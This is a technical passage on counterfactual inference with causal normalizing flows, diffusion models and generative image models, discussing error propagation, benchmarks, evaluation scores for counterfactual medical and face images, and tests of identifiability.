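If two variables affect each other, no causal order exists and an autoregressive flow has to leave out one direction. Suppose that doctors raise the dose when symptoms get worse, while the drug reduces symptoms, and that the records contain only the values at which the two settle:

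A = 0.5Y + U_A  
Y = −A + U_Y

Let the noise terms be independent standard normals. A patient with a dose of 1 and a score of 2 has U_A = 0 and U_Y = 3. Holding the dose at 0 would break the loop and give a score of 3.

A flow that treats dose as the cause learns a slope of −0.4 instead of −1 and predicts a score of 2.4. Its slope is wrong because the symptoms' noise also influences the dose through the loop, which has the same effect as a hidden common cause. A flow that treats symptoms as the cause leaves the score at 2 and learns a slope of −0.25 for the dose's response to symptoms, although the true slope is +0.5. Both flows fit the joint distribution perfectly.

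Adding time can remove the loop. *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) handles models with cycles by giving them a time-dependent definition. If the hospital records doses and symptoms every day, today's dose can depend on yesterday's symptoms, and today's symptoms on today's dose. Every arrow then points forwards in time, and the user can fit an ordinary conditional flow to each step. This works only if the measurements are frequent enough, because weekly averages would combine several rounds of adjustment and the loop would reappear.

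## Accuracy when the assumptions hold

Even when every assumption behind the percentile formula holds, the theorems of Lu and colleagues and of Chen and Du guarantee correct counterfactuals only when the data distribution is known exactly. A flow learns that distribution from a limited sample and never fits it perfectly, so the accuracy of its counterfactuals depends on how errors in the fit carry through abduction and prediction.

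### How fitting errors reach the counterfactual

The arithmetic is easiest for a location-scale mechanism, Y = m(t) + s(t)·u. As before, the counterfactual under t′ for a case with outcome y under t is

y′ = m(t′) + s(t′) · (y − m(t)) / s(t)

Suppose the fitted m(t) is too high by e and everything else is right. Abduction then gives a noise value that is too low by e/s(t), and prediction multiplies this error by s(t′). The counterfactual shifts by

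−e · s(t′) / s(t)

If the scale is 1 under t and 3 under t′, overestimating the starting mean, m(t), by 0.1 lowers the counterfactual by 0.3. Going from the wide distribution to the narrow one, the same error in the starting mean lowers it by only about 0.03. An error in the target mean, m(t′) in the first case, shifts the counterfactual by the same amount. If the scales are equal and the model overestimates both means by the same amount, the two errors cancel.

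Errors in the scale have a larger effect on cases further from the mean. If the fitted s(t) is 10% too high, abduction returns u/1.1 instead of u. With s(t′) = 3, the error in the counterfactual is about −0.27u. This is zero for a case at the mean, −0.27 for a case one standard deviation above it, and −0.82 for a case three standard deviations above it.

For normal noise, we can combine these errors into a rough margin. Suppose the model estimates the mean and scale separately from n cases at t and n′ cases at t′. The standard error of the counterfactual is then approximately

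s(t′) · √[ (1 + u²/2) · (1/n + 1/n′) ]

With 1,000 cases at each of t and t′, this is about 4% of s(t′) for a case at the mean and 10% for a case three standard deviations away. If only 20 cases have t′, the figures rise to 23% and 53%, no matter how many cases have t.

A flexible flow also has to learn the shape of each distribution. Let a be the error in the case's estimated percentile under t, and b the error in the estimated percentile of the true counterfactual under t′. To a first approximation, the counterfactual is off by

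(a − b) / p(y′ | t′)

Percentile errors matter most in the tails, because they are divided by the density, which is small there. If we estimate a standard normal distribution from 1,000 cases without assuming its shape, the standard error is 0.04 at the median, 0.12 at the 99th percentile and 0.30 at the 99.9th. Assuming the normal shape reduces the standard error at the 99.9th percentile to 0.08.

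### What the convergence theorems bound

Several theorems describe how quickly such models improve with more data. *Transport for Conditional Sampling* reviews the main results, which the table shows, with N as the number of cases. In the first two rows, d is the number of variables. In the third, k is the number of components in the outcome and q is the number of parents. s, α and β measure smoothness, roughly the number of derivatives the densities have.

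| Model | What the theorem bounds | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular monotone map | Average squared error in the map and its slopes | N^(−1/2) if d < 2s; N^(−s/d) if d > 2s |
| Triangular monotone map | Hellinger distance from the true joint distribution | N^(−α/(2α + d)) |
| Conditional diffusion model | Total variation distance from the true conditional distribution, averaged over parent values | N^(−1/(2 + k/α + q/β)), up to logarithmic factors |

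Hellinger and total variation distance both measure how much two distributions differ. In the third row, with one outcome, one parent and a smoothness of 2 for both, halving the error takes 8 times as much data. With five parents, it takes 32 times as much. For continuous flows, the known rate behaves as if there were one more variable, because the velocity also depends on time.

None of these results bounds the error of an individual counterfactual. The first comes closest, because the same rate holds for the map from data to noise and for its inverse, and a counterfactual needs both. But it averages the error over parent values as they occur in the data, while a counterfactual may combine a case's noise with rare parent values. It also requires densities that stay above a positive constant on a bounded region, which excludes the normal distribution.

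A good fit to the joint distribution does not guarantee a good fit at each parent value. If 1% of patients took a drug, a flow could be completely wrong about their outcomes, and the total variation distance between the true and learned joint distributions would still be at most 0.01.

*The Causal Round Trip* does give a bound on counterfactual error. It was written for diffusion models, but the inequality holds for any model that encodes an outcome as noise and decodes it again:

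average squared error ≤ 2R + 2L²D

R is the average squared change in an outcome when the model encodes it and decodes it with the same parents. R is zero for an exactly invertible flow. L limits how steeply the decoded outcome can change with the noise. D is the average squared difference between the noise the model recovers from the observed outcome and the noise it would recover from the true counterfactual outcome. Nobody observes the true counterfactual outcome, so we cannot compute D from data.

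The paper bounds D by the error in what the diffusion network learns. This step needs a further assumption, such as monotonicity, because the network learns only about distributions. In the earlier mirror model, where treatment reverses everyone's rank, even a perfectly trained network would recover different noise from the two outcomes. Another theorem bounds how far the training loss exceeds the best achievable value. This bound grows in proportion to the number of variables and shrinks with the square root of the sample size, but it too applies to the fit, not to the counterfactuals.

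### Heavy tails and separate clusters

Most flows start from normally distributed noise, which rarely takes extreme values. If the outcome has extreme values much more often, as incomes and insurance claims do, the slope of the map from noise to outcome has to grow without limit. Many networks can only learn maps with a limited slope, so they stay wrong in the tails however much data they are trained on.

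Suppose untreated outcomes are standard normal, while treated outcomes follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails. An untreated patient with an outcome of 3.09 is at the 99.9th percentile, and the 99.9th percentile of treated outcomes is 10.2. An affine flow matches the treated standard deviation of 1.73 and predicts 5.4 for this patient.

Heavy tails do less harm when they are equally heavy for all parent values. If Y = m(t) + s(t)·u and u has heavy tails but finite variance, an affine flow with normal noise fits the data badly but still estimates the means and the ratio of the scales correctly in large samples, so its counterfactuals are right. This may explain why Javaloy and colleagues found that the wrong noise distribution worsened their flow's fit but barely changed its counterfactual errors.

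*Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* tested how well flows that transform normal noise estimate the distribution of outcomes if everyone received the same treatment. It used three simulated outcomes, with 1,000 cases and 50 repetitions. The average error, measured as the area between the estimated and true cumulative distribution curves, was 0.13 for a normal outcome and 1.04 for a heavy-tailed one whose tails depended on a covariate. The two outcomes have different spreads, so the ratio of these errors doesn't exactly measure their relative difficulty.

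The values of the third outcome formed separate clusters. A continuous map cannot split connected noise into disconnected pieces, so a flow always places some probability in the gaps between clusters, and it can produce a counterfactual where no real outcome occurs.

The paper's solution is to start the flow from the observed outcomes of treated patients instead of from normal noise. If every kind of patient has some chance of being treated, these outcomes have the same range and tail behaviour as the target distribution, so the flow only has to correct for which patients were treated. This greatly reduced the error for the heavy-tailed and clustered outcomes. In another test, which combined real covariates from a study of 401(k) retirement plans with simulated clustered outcomes, the error was 0.04, compared with 0.07 for a similar method that started from normal noise.

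This remedy works for populations, but it does not link one patient's outcomes under two treatments. The paper states that its samples are not individual counterfactuals.

### Rare combinations, extrapolation and long chains

An intervention can create combinations of parent values that the data do not contain. *CAFE* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states the exact requirement for additive-noise models: for every variable the intervention does not set, the counterfactual values of its parents must lie within the range of combinations that occur in the population. It is not enough for each value to occur separately, because two models that fit the data perfectly can disagree about any combination outside that range.

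With normal noise, every combination of values is possible in principle, so the condition always holds, but this helps little in practice. Suppose x₂ = 10x₁ − u₂ with standard normal noise, and both x₁ and x₂ affect x₃. When x₁ = 1, x₂ has a mean of 10, so setting it to 0 puts it ten standard deviations below its mean. The theorem still guarantees a unique counterfactual, but a flow trained on any realistic sample has to extrapolate to estimate it.

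Errors also propagate along causal chains. If a mechanism has slope b in its parent, an error of δ in the parent's counterfactual value adds about bδ to the child's error. In the earlier chain, where x₃ = 3x₂ + u₃, an error of 0.1 in x₂ becomes 0.3 in x₃, plus any error from the last mechanism itself. Slopes below 1 in magnitude shrink earlier errors. Systematic mistakes are worse because they multiply. If a model overestimates every slope by 5%, it overestimates the total effect by 28% along a chain of five arrows and by 63% along a chain of ten.

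### Exact and approximate inversion

Javaloy and colleagues found that causal normalizing flows had small counterfactual errors when given the true graph. Poinsot and colleagues repeated one of the tests and got the same result.

Diffusion models are the main alternative. They turn data into noise in many small steps, using a network that predicts the noise at each one. The standard way of encoding an observed outcome, called DDIM inversion, assumes that this prediction stays constant during a step. The resulting errors accumulate, so decoding does not exactly recover the original outcome. *The Causal Round Trip* instead uses BELM, which combines the predictions from two neighbouring steps in a formula with an exact algebraic inverse.

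The paper compared both versions with a classical additive-noise model and a conditional normalizing flow on a benchmark with known individual effects. The table shows the average and standard deviation of the error over five runs.

| Model | Error in individual effects |
|---|---|
| Diffusion, exact inversion | 1,072 ± 152 |
| Additive-noise model | 1,533 ± 134 |
| Diffusion, approximate inversion | 2,086 ± 788 |
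| Conditional normalizing flow | 442,230 ± 66,964 |

The flow probably produced values far outside the data, because of extrapolation or a numerical problem. The paper instead blames training by likelihood, which cannot single out the right invertible map, but this cannot explain an error of 442,230. If a model fits the outcome distribution at every parent value, its counterfactuals have the same spread as real outcomes, even when it assigns them to the wrong cases. Such mix-ups could produce an error this large only if the outcomes had a standard deviation of more than 100,000, which is hard to reconcile with the other models' errors. The flow's training loss converged smoothly in every run, so smooth convergence is weak evidence that a model's counterfactuals are accurate.

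The paper also scores how well each model recovers the true noise. For exactly invertible models, the score is e^(−δ), where δ is the squared error in the noise divided by the noise's mean square. The winning model scored 0.368 in every run, so δ = 1. If the noise has mean zero, a model would get the same score by guessing zero every time. The flow scored 0.157, which corresponds to a δ of about 1.85, close to the 2 expected for unrelated noise with the same spread. The score also penalises relabellings of the noise that do not affect any counterfactual.

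Exact inversion did help in two other tests. In one, the outcome was proportional to the square of the noise, which prevented any model from fully recovering the noise. The error was 0.77 with exact inversion and 1.38 without it, but the approximate version matched the outcome distribution better, so ranking the models by fit would have picked the less accurate one. In the other test, where the true average effect was 202, switching to approximate inversion raised the error from 12 to 18. Removing an extra prediction term from the training objective raised it to 65, so this term mattered much more there than exact inversion.

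### Pretrained models

All the models so far learn from the dataset at hand. Han and colleagues' model, CAFE, instead learns in advance from a huge number of simulated systems with 3 to 64 variables, random graphs, and random neural networks with additive noise as mechanisms. Because the systems are simulated, the true counterfactuals are available as training targets. Given a new dataset, one case and an intervention, the trained network returns a probability distribution for the counterfactual outcome in a fraction of a second, without a causal graph or further training.

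Han and colleagues tested it on seven simulated systems from the C-Suite benchmark, using 2,000 cases as data for each prediction. The table shows the root-mean-square counterfactual error. "No change" means predicting that the outcome stays as observed.

| System | No change | CAREFL | Causal normalizing flow | CAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collider, linear | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Fork, linear | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
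| Fork, nonlinear | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Nine variables, backdoor | 0.74 | 0.61 | 1.57 | 0.15 |
| Nine variables, weak effects | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.86 | 0.14 |
| Simpson, nonlinear | 1.36 | 1.36 | 2.48 | 0.93 |
| Simpson, with a product term | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.20 |

CAFE beat both flows on every system, but Han and colleagues gave the flows a partial graph estimated from the data, not the true graph. In the two forks, the treatment does not affect the outcome, so a flow with the correct graph would leave the outcome unchanged and make no error. The flows' errors there come entirely from the wrong graph. On the product system, both flows match "no change" to two decimals, probably because their graphs contained no path from treatment to outcome. The comparison therefore shows the value of CAFE when the graph is unknown, but not whether it is more accurate than a flow whose assumptions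 hold.

The last two rows also show that estimates of identifiable counterfactuals can be inaccurate. Han and colleagues prove that the exact data distribution determines every counterfactual in all seven systems, given additive noise and some technical conditions. Yet with 2,000 cases, CAFE's error on the Simpson systems was only 32% and 12% lower than that of the "no change" prediction. These systems suit CAFE because they have additive noise, like its training data.

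CAFE can also represent uncertainty about the causal graph. Han and colleagues built a system of three normally distributed variables, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, that fits all six causal orders equally well. If the orders are weighted equally, a change in treatment has a 1/2 probability of leaving the outcome unchanged, a 1/3 probability of moving it by half as much as the treatment, and a 1/6 probability of moving it by a third as much. A flow with a fixed order would return only one of these answers. The error in CAFE's average prediction fell from 0.46 with 50 cases to 0.09 with 1,000, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. More data improved its estimate of the distribution but could not identify the correct order.

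Two more realistic simulations, each with 1,000 cases as data, went beyond CAFE's assumptions or its usual test systems. In one, based on vineyard experiments in Tuscany, the models predicted how a different harvest time would have changed a batch of grapes. CAFE's average error in sugar content was 2.0%, compared with 2.5% for CAREFL, 4.2% for the causal normalizing flow and 6.8% for predicting "no change". The other simulated a production line for magnetic valves, with 104 hidden variables. CAFE correctly predicted whether a component would have passed inspection under a moderate pressing force 98% of the time, but predicting "no change" was correct 93% to 94% of the time. Under a much higher force, CAFE was correct 100% of the time and the causal normalizing flow 21% to 24%, again with an estimated graph.

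### The case for stricter synthetic experiments

Poinsot and colleagues argue that causal machine learning needs simulated data, because no real dataset contains the counterfactual outcomes of its cases. Practitioners often distrust results from such data, and Poinsot and colleagues think the problem is how researchers design the simulations. Even small design choices can change the ranking of methods. Earlier work they cite altered only the outcome formulas in a popular benchmark and found that different methods performed best.

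Simulations based on real data still have this problem. Poinsot and colleagues examined RealCause, which trains a generative model on real data to produce realistic benchmark datasets. On one version of a standard dataset, where the true average effect was 4.02, they reproduced the published error of 0.17. With 20 other random seeds, the error averaged 0.38 and reached 1.77. With one seed and 100 versions of the dataset, it averaged 0.95 and reached 9.45.

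RealCause checks whether the generated data resemble the real data. Keeping only the models that passed made a statistically significant difference to the error in 1 of the 100 versions. At the 5% level used, chance alone would produce about five such differences.

Poinsot and colleagues ask researchers to report five things about any synthetic experiment: which causal models it covers, which causal questions, what training data, how an algorithm generates them, and how often each kind of system occurs as a result. The last item matters because the average error depends on the mix of systems tested. They also want researchers to test methods outside their assumptions and to consider stability and computing requirements as well as accuracy.

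A proposed experiment on causal normalizing flows would use random graphs, random neural networks as mechanisms, uniform noise and 1,000 training cases. The interventions would use only values that occur in the training data. Some mechanisms would be invertible and others not, so researchers could study how the error depends on invertibility. The C-Suite comparison is much narrower, because each dataset comes from one fixed system and the five repetitions only split the same cases differently.

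Shared benchmarks would make results easier to compare, but Poinsot and colleagues found two open platforms, CauseMe and CausalBench, and neither included counterfactual tasks. They also acknowledge that even a better-designed simulation contains only the complications its designers thought of.

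## Counterfactual images and how they are scored

To show what a patient's brain scan would have looked like with a smaller brain volume, researchers usually split the causal model in two. Conditional flows handle attributes such as age and brain volume, and a separate generator turns them into an image. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used this design for brain scans and chest X-rays in 2023, and later work mostly follows it.

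Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference*, give an example in which genotype, sex and age affect brain volume. Age and brain volume in turn affect the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled cavities at the centre of the brain. All five attributes affect the scan. To change the brain volume, the model goes through three steps:

1. The attribute flows infer the patient's noise term for ventricle volume and compute the new ventricle volume. Genotype, sex and age stay as they were.
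2. The generator infers the image's own noise from the scan and the old attributes.
3. The generator produces a new scan from the same noise and the new attributes.

The first step involves only single numbers, so the percentile formula applies if the mechanisms are monotone. The other two steps are harder to justify. The image's noise has to represent everything about the scan that the graph leaves out, such as cortical folds, slice depth and scanner settings. It has thousands of dimensions and no natural order.

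### What each generator treats as noise

Pawlowski and colleagues used a *variational autoencoder* (VAE). Its encoder compresses the image x into a short code z, and its decoder turns the code and the attributes into a mean and a standard deviation for every pixel:

x = μ(z, pa) + σ(z, pa) · ε

The noise therefore consists of z, which the encoder estimates, and the residual ε = (x − μ)/σ, which holds the fine detail that the decoder missed. The counterfactual uses the same z and ε with the new attributes. But Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) warn in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* that z is not the exogenous variable of the causal model. It may contain information about the attributes, and the decoder may not separate the effects of different attributes.

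De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the single code with a hierarchy of codes, from coarse to fine, which gives much sharper images. In one version, the codes are independent of the attributes, as exogenous noise should be. In the other, the distribution of the codes depends on the attributes, so the codes become intermediate variables between the attributes and the image. A user can then change the attributes while keeping the codes (the direct effect), change only the codes (the indirect effect), or change both.

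These models can ignore the new attributes. If the code for a handwritten 4 already identifies the digit, the decoder can reconstruct the image without using the digit label, and asking for a 7 returns another 4. To prevent this, the 2023 paper adds a second round of training. It first trains networks to predict each attribute from an image, then adjusts the generator until those networks predict the requested attributes from its counterfactuals. A constraint keeps the fit to the original data from getting worse.

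Diffusion models have the same weakness, which Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) correct in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* by guiding generation towards the new attributes. Their simplest version runs the diffusion model backwards to get a noise image, which mostly records spatial structure. A second version adds a code from an encoder. This code stays fixed during generation and helps to preserve high-level features such as the shape of a face. A third version also adjusts a small input to the network at every step, so that the guided path stays close to the path that led from the original image to the noise. They acknowledge that the code is not identifiable, so different codes can fit the same data and lead to different counterfactuals.

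| Generator | What it treats as the image's noise | How it recovers the noise |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | A short code and a residual for each pixel | Encoder for the code, exact formula for the residual |
| Hierarchical VAE | Codes at several scales and a residual | The same |
| Diffusion with semantic abduction | A noise image, a code and, in one version, an adjusted input for each step | Running the model backwards, an encoder, and optimisation |
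| Flow matching | A noise image | Solving the flow's equation backwards |

The noise in each row depends on the generator's design, so two generators can divide the same scan into attributes and noise differently. Only flow matching with optimal transport has a theorem that singles out one division, and the theorem requires the generator to be trained for that purpose.

### Four scores

True counterfactuals aren't available for real scans, so researchers check properties that every correct counterfactual must have. Galles and Pearl listed three in 1998, and Monteiro and colleagues turned them into scores. In the notation used here, x′ = f(x, pa, pa′) is the image a model returns when the attributes of image x change from pa to pa′. The distance between images is d, and a(x′) is the set of attributes that a separate network predicts from x′.

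| Score | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | Does changing nothing return the same image? | d(x, f(x, pa, pa)) |
| Reversibility | Does undoing a change restore the image? | d(x, f(x′, pa′, pa)) |
| Effectiveness | Does the image show the requested attributes? | Difference between a(x′) and pa′ |
| Identity preservation | Does the image still show the same subject? | Usually d(x, x′) |

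Composition and reversibility are useful for finding faults in a generator. Repeating the empty edit many times makes small distortions visible, such as a gradual blur. But *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a model that always returns the original image gets a perfect score on both. According to *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025), which reports only effectiveness and reversibility, composition is not well defined with guidance.

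Effectiveness is low for a model that changes nothing, but the score depends on the network used to estimate the attributes. If most old patients in the data are ill, the network may estimate age from signs of illness, and an edit that made a young patient look ill instead of old would then score well. Monteiro and colleagues suggest resampling the training data so that the attributes are independent, which is possible only if every combination of attributes occurs in the data.

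A model can also show the requested attribute but get its downstream effects wrong. For chest X-rays, *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) trains a network to predict an attribute from its effects, without seeing the image. After an edit, a second network estimates those effects from the new image. If the effects changed as the causal graph requires, the first network should predict the attribute's new value from them. This check still applies to typical patients rather than a specific one, because many different values can be plausible for one patient.

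Identity preservation is the hardest of the four to measure. Many papers use LPIPS, which measures the distance between two images using features from a pretrained network. Posada, Karbole and colleagues (2026), in *When the Edit Changes the Patient*, object that using such distances conflates preserving identity with making a small change. A small edit can remove the details that distinguish one eye from another, and a correct image of severe disease may differ a lot from the original.

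One study tested three text-driven image editors, none with a causal model, on 43,165 retinal scans of people with age-related macular degeneration. One editor adds noise to the scan and then removes it under a new description. With its settings chosen only for realism and successful edits, four clinically trained readers judged more often that the edited scan showed a different eye than that it showed the same one. A weaker setting preserved identity better, with little loss of realism or editing success. For the other two editors, the readers did about as well as they did on pairs of real scans.

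*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) also scores realism, by comparing the distributions of real and generated images, and minimality, meaning whether only the requested attribute changed.

### How a wrong model can pass

An exactly invertible flow returns the original image if a user leaves the attributes unchanged, or changes them and then changes them back. Even an untrained flow would therefore get perfect scores for composition and reversibility.

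To score well on effectiveness, a flow only has to learn the distribution of images at each attribute value. Its counterfactuals then look like real images with the requested attributes, and a good predictor will detect those attributes. A flow that relabels the noise differently for each attribute value can fit the same distributions, and it then scores equally well on all three measures and on realism. But its counterfactual for a healthy patient's scan may be the diseased version of another patient's scan.

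Distance scores do differ between such flows, but the flow with the smallest distance is not always correct. In the earlier example with two outcome components, the optimal transport map would have the smallest distance even if the real treatment rotated the noise.

The ellipse experiment, where the truth is known, shows how misleading the scores can be. The last column repeats the errors given earlier, and the other columns come from the same tests by De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues.

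| Model | Composition | Reversibility | True counterfactual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport, separate pairing for each angle | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.8% |
| Optimal transport, one pairing for all angles | 0.06 | 0.35 | 47% |
| Random disturbances during abduction | 2.95 | 4.17 | 3.1% |

The second model scores much better than the third on composition and reversibility, but its counterfactuals are 15 times less accurate. Neither score shows that the second model's noise depends on the angle. The 2025 paper itself warns that good scores are not evidence of causal validity.

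Halpern proved that the three properties are complete, meaning that any counterfactuals that satisfy them fit some causal model, though not necessarily the one that produced the data.

### Digits, faces and chest X-rays

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues first tested the hierarchical VAE on handwritten digits with known rules for stroke thickness and brightness. They changed a randomly chosen attribute of each image and measured how closely the result matched the intended values. They also measured random images that the same model generated with those attributes, without using the original digit.

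| Images | Thickness error | Brightness error | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE of Pawlowski and colleagues | 0.177 | 9.6 | 89.5% |
| Hierarchical VAE, counterfactuals | 0.148 | 2.2 | 99.2% |
| Hierarchical VAE, random images | 0.186 | 2.7 | 98.0% |

The hierarchical model was clearly better than the older one. But its random images, which are unrelated to the original handwriting, scored almost as well on effectiveness as its counterfactuals, so effectiveness alone gives little evidence that a model can answer counterfactual questions.

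Rasal and colleagues found the opposite problem in an earlier diffusion model, DiffSCM. They had each model change the digit and expressed the pixel errors as percentages of the brightness range.

| Model | Composition | Reversibility | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffSCM | 0.41 | 1.31 | 17.0% |
| Noise image only, guidance 1.5 | 0.62 | 2.56 | 99.6% |
| Noise image only, guidance 3 | 1.92 | 3.42 | 99.95% |
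| With semantic code, guidance 1.5 | 0.34 | 2.53 | 97.5% |
| With semantic code, guidance 3 | 1.20 | 3.17 | 99.9% |

DiffSCM had the best reversibility because it rarely made the requested change, which left little to undo. For the new models, stronger guidance improved effectiveness but worsened the other two scores. On photographs of celebrities, the semantic code reduced this trade-off. When the models added or removed glasses with a guidance strength of 2, the code cut the LPIPS distance from 0.171 to 0.096, while the success score fell from 99.1 to 96.9 out of 100. The method also removed 95% of the triangular skin markers and 92% of the circular ones from mammograms.

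The table compares several models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays. The assumed causal graph contains sex, race, age and pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Each column shows how well a network could predict an attribute from an image after the model had changed that attribute. For disease and race, the figure is the probability that the network ranks an image with the attribute above one without it, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

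| Images | Disease | Race | Age error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 0.944 | 0.953 | 6.2 years |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.724 | 0.584 | 10.1 years |
| Hierarchical VAE, second round of training | 0.982 | 0.867 | 6.6 years |
| Ordinary flow matching | 0.930 | 0.931 | 6.9 years |
| Optimal transport, separate pairings | 0.921 | 0.953 | 7.0 years |
| Optimal transport, mixed pairing | 0.884 | 0.880 | 7.7 years |

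Before its second round of training, the hierarchical VAE mostly failed to change race in an image when instructed to. Afterwards, its edited images were easier to classify by disease than real X-rays. The model may have exaggerated the disease, or it may have learned to produce images that one particular predictor classifies easily, since the 2023 paper used the same predictors for this training and for scoring. In 2025, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues therefore counted any score above or below that of real images as an error.

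The flows did not need the extra training and had fewer side effects. After a change of disease, the race score was 0.947 for optimal transport with separate pairings and 0.793 for the retrained VAE. Mixing attributes in one pairing worsened the results, as it did on the ellipses.

Optimal transport and ordinary flow matching scored about the same, each ahead on some attributes, although the uniqueness theorem covers only optimal transport. Training probably approximated optimal transport poorly, because each batch held 64 images of almost 37,000 pixels each. Even a perfect approximation might not change these scores much, since they do not measure how the model pairs images across attribute values.

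Reversibility depended heavily on how precisely the solver followed the flow. With 50 solver steps, changing an image and then reversing the change left an average pixel error of 20.6, compared with 2.9 for the hierarchical VAE. Without retraining, the flow's error fell to 1.2 with 250 steps and to 0.5 with a solver that used adaptive step sizes.

### Abduction and inversion

Many recent systems do not train an image generator as part of a causal model. They take a large pretrained generator, run it backwards to get a noise image, and call this step abduction. Vishnubhatla and colleagues separate two ideas that this usage merges:

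- *Abduction* starts from a declared causal model and some evidence. It returns the distribution of that model's exogenous variables given the evidence.
- *Inversion* starts from a generator G, an image x and a description c. It returns any state z for which G(z, c) is approximately x.

Abduction has whatever guarantees the causal model's assumptions provide, and is only as trustworthy as those assumptions. Inversion is a numerical procedure that guarantees nothing about causes. The two are the same when the generator is, and was trained as, the causal model's image mechanism. With a frozen generator, there is no particular reason to think the recovered noise represents the patient, so whether using it helps has to be tested experimentally.

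The paper then asks what the usual scores could reveal about this step. It calls an editing method *faithful* if a perfect reader of attributes, ℓ, always finds the requested values in the edited image:

ℓ( T(x, pa′) ) = pa′

Here T is the editing method. If two faithful methods receive their requests from the same attribute model, both produce edited images with exactly the requested attributes pa′. The joint distribution of old and new attributes is then the same for both methods, so every score computed from attributes is equal, however different the images look. A method that replaced each scan with another patient's scan would also be faithful, as long as the replacement had the attributes pa′. Real methods differ in effectiveness, but according to this result the difference measures only how much of each request they failed to carry out.

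If attribute scores cannot justify inversion, a method without it deserves a test. Vishnubhatla and colleagues adapt one from image editing, called FlowEdit, which works with any flow-matching generator. Let v be the generator's velocity network and z the edited image, which starts as a copy of the original x. At each time t, running from near 1 down to 0, the method does the following:

1. Mix the original with fresh random noise e, which gives s = (1 − t)x + te.
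2. Add the changes made so far, which gives r = s + (z − x).
3. Compute v(r, t, pa′) − v(s, t, pa), average it over several draws of e, and move z accordingly.

The attribute flows still perform abduction for the attributes, but the method infers no noise for the image. It ties the result to the patient by starting from the patient's own image. If the request changes nothing, then pa′ = pa and r = s, so the difference is zero and the image stays the same, which makes composition exact for any number of steps. Inversion, by contrast, has errors in both directions that do not fully cancel.

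### Faces and brain scans without inversion

Vishnubhatla and colleagues compared the two approaches on 19,962 test photographs of celebrities, using the same frozen generator, Stable Diffusion 3. They measured success with an F1 score, which is 1 when a classifier always finds the requested attribute.

| Attribute changed | Success, inversion | Success, inversion-free | LPIPS, inversion | LPIPS, inversion-free |
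|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.856 | 0.866 | 0.369 | 0.078 |
| Male | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| No beard | 0.522 | 0.215 | 0.351 | 0.055 |
| Bald | 0.405 | 0.039 | 0.397 | 0.049 |

For age and sex, the inversion-free method made the intended change about as often and altered the image far less. It mostly failed to change baldness, so the small distance between its baldness edits and the original images means little, and the paper leaves that result out of its ranking.

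A second experiment used a smaller generator trained from scratch. With equal computation, the inversion-free method was more successful on all four attributes (0.674 against 0.539 for age, for example) and stayed closer to the original image on three of them. The advantage of inversion in the first experiment therefore depended on the generator.

This smaller generator also had a fault that neither score detected. For many requests it produced a similar face, whoever was in the original photograph. The face had the requested attribute, and its distance from the original was no larger than that of a genuine edit. For baldness, both methods had a distance of about 0.43, not far below the 0.52 for random faces generated without using the original.

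The last experiment used brain scans from ADNI, a study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease. The models raised the ventricle volume to the 95th percentile in 273 images, three slices from each of 91 people. Both methods again used one frozen generator.

| Measure | Inversion | Inversion-free |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the requested increase achieved | 82.1% | 46.8% |
| LPIPS before any edit | 0.051 | 0.022 |
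| LPIPS after the edit, median | 0.149 | 0.062 |
| LPIPS after undoing the edit | 0.435 | 0.047 |
| Unstable images | 15 of 273 | 0 of 273 |

Inversion achieved nearly twice as much of the increase, but it disturbed the scan even before any edit and sometimes failed badly. The largest gap is in the fourth row. The paper discusses it under composition, but making a change and then undoing it tests reversibility, which the exactness result does not cover. Part of the gap may arise because the inversion-free method made a smaller change and so had less to undo.

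Vishnubhatla and colleagues recommend inversion when achieving the full change matters most, and the inversion-free method when the rest of the anatomy must stay the same. Neither method guarantees that the enlarged ventricles are the ones this patient would have had. An edit that achieves 47% of the requested increase is also not the requested counterfactual, even if it preserves the rest of the scan well.

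## Testing the assumptions and bounding the answer

Even when nobody can check a flow's counterfactuals directly, an analyst can measure how much equally good models disagree and look for other measurements of the same cases that contradict a model.

### Searching for a model that disagrees

Counterfactuals are identifiable if all models that fit the data agree on them. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman turn this definition into a computer search for a counterexample. For each variable, the search has two steps:

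1. Train a conditional generative model in the usual way. Let θ₁ be its parameters and L(θ₁) its training loss, which for a flow is the negative log-likelihood.
2. Train a rival model of the same design, with parameters θ₂, to fit the data equally well but disagree with the original as much as possible:

maximise D(θ₁, θ₂) subject to L(θ₂) = L(θ₁)

In their experiments, D is the average squared difference between the two models' counterfactuals. The algorithm estimates D by taking cases from the data and giving each one new parent values drawn at random from the same data. If the rival model were correct, D would be the original model's error.

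Gradient-based training cannot easily enforce the equality, so Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman first minimised λL(θ₂) − D(θ₁, θ₂), where λ sets the importance of the fit. Training was unstable because D can grow without limit. They therefore replaced this loss with

L(θ₂) + (D(θ₁, θ₂) − δ)²

where δ is a target for the disagreement. They train a new rival for each of several targets and note where the fit starts to suffer. They also divide D by the average squared change that the interventions cause. A value of 1 then means that the two models differ by as much as the intervention changes the outcome.

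One test used the mechanism that makes thicker digits brighter, which satisfies the conditions of the percentile formula. The rival flow's likelihood got worse as soon as the target rose above zero, so the search found no flow with different counterfactuals that fit the data equally well.

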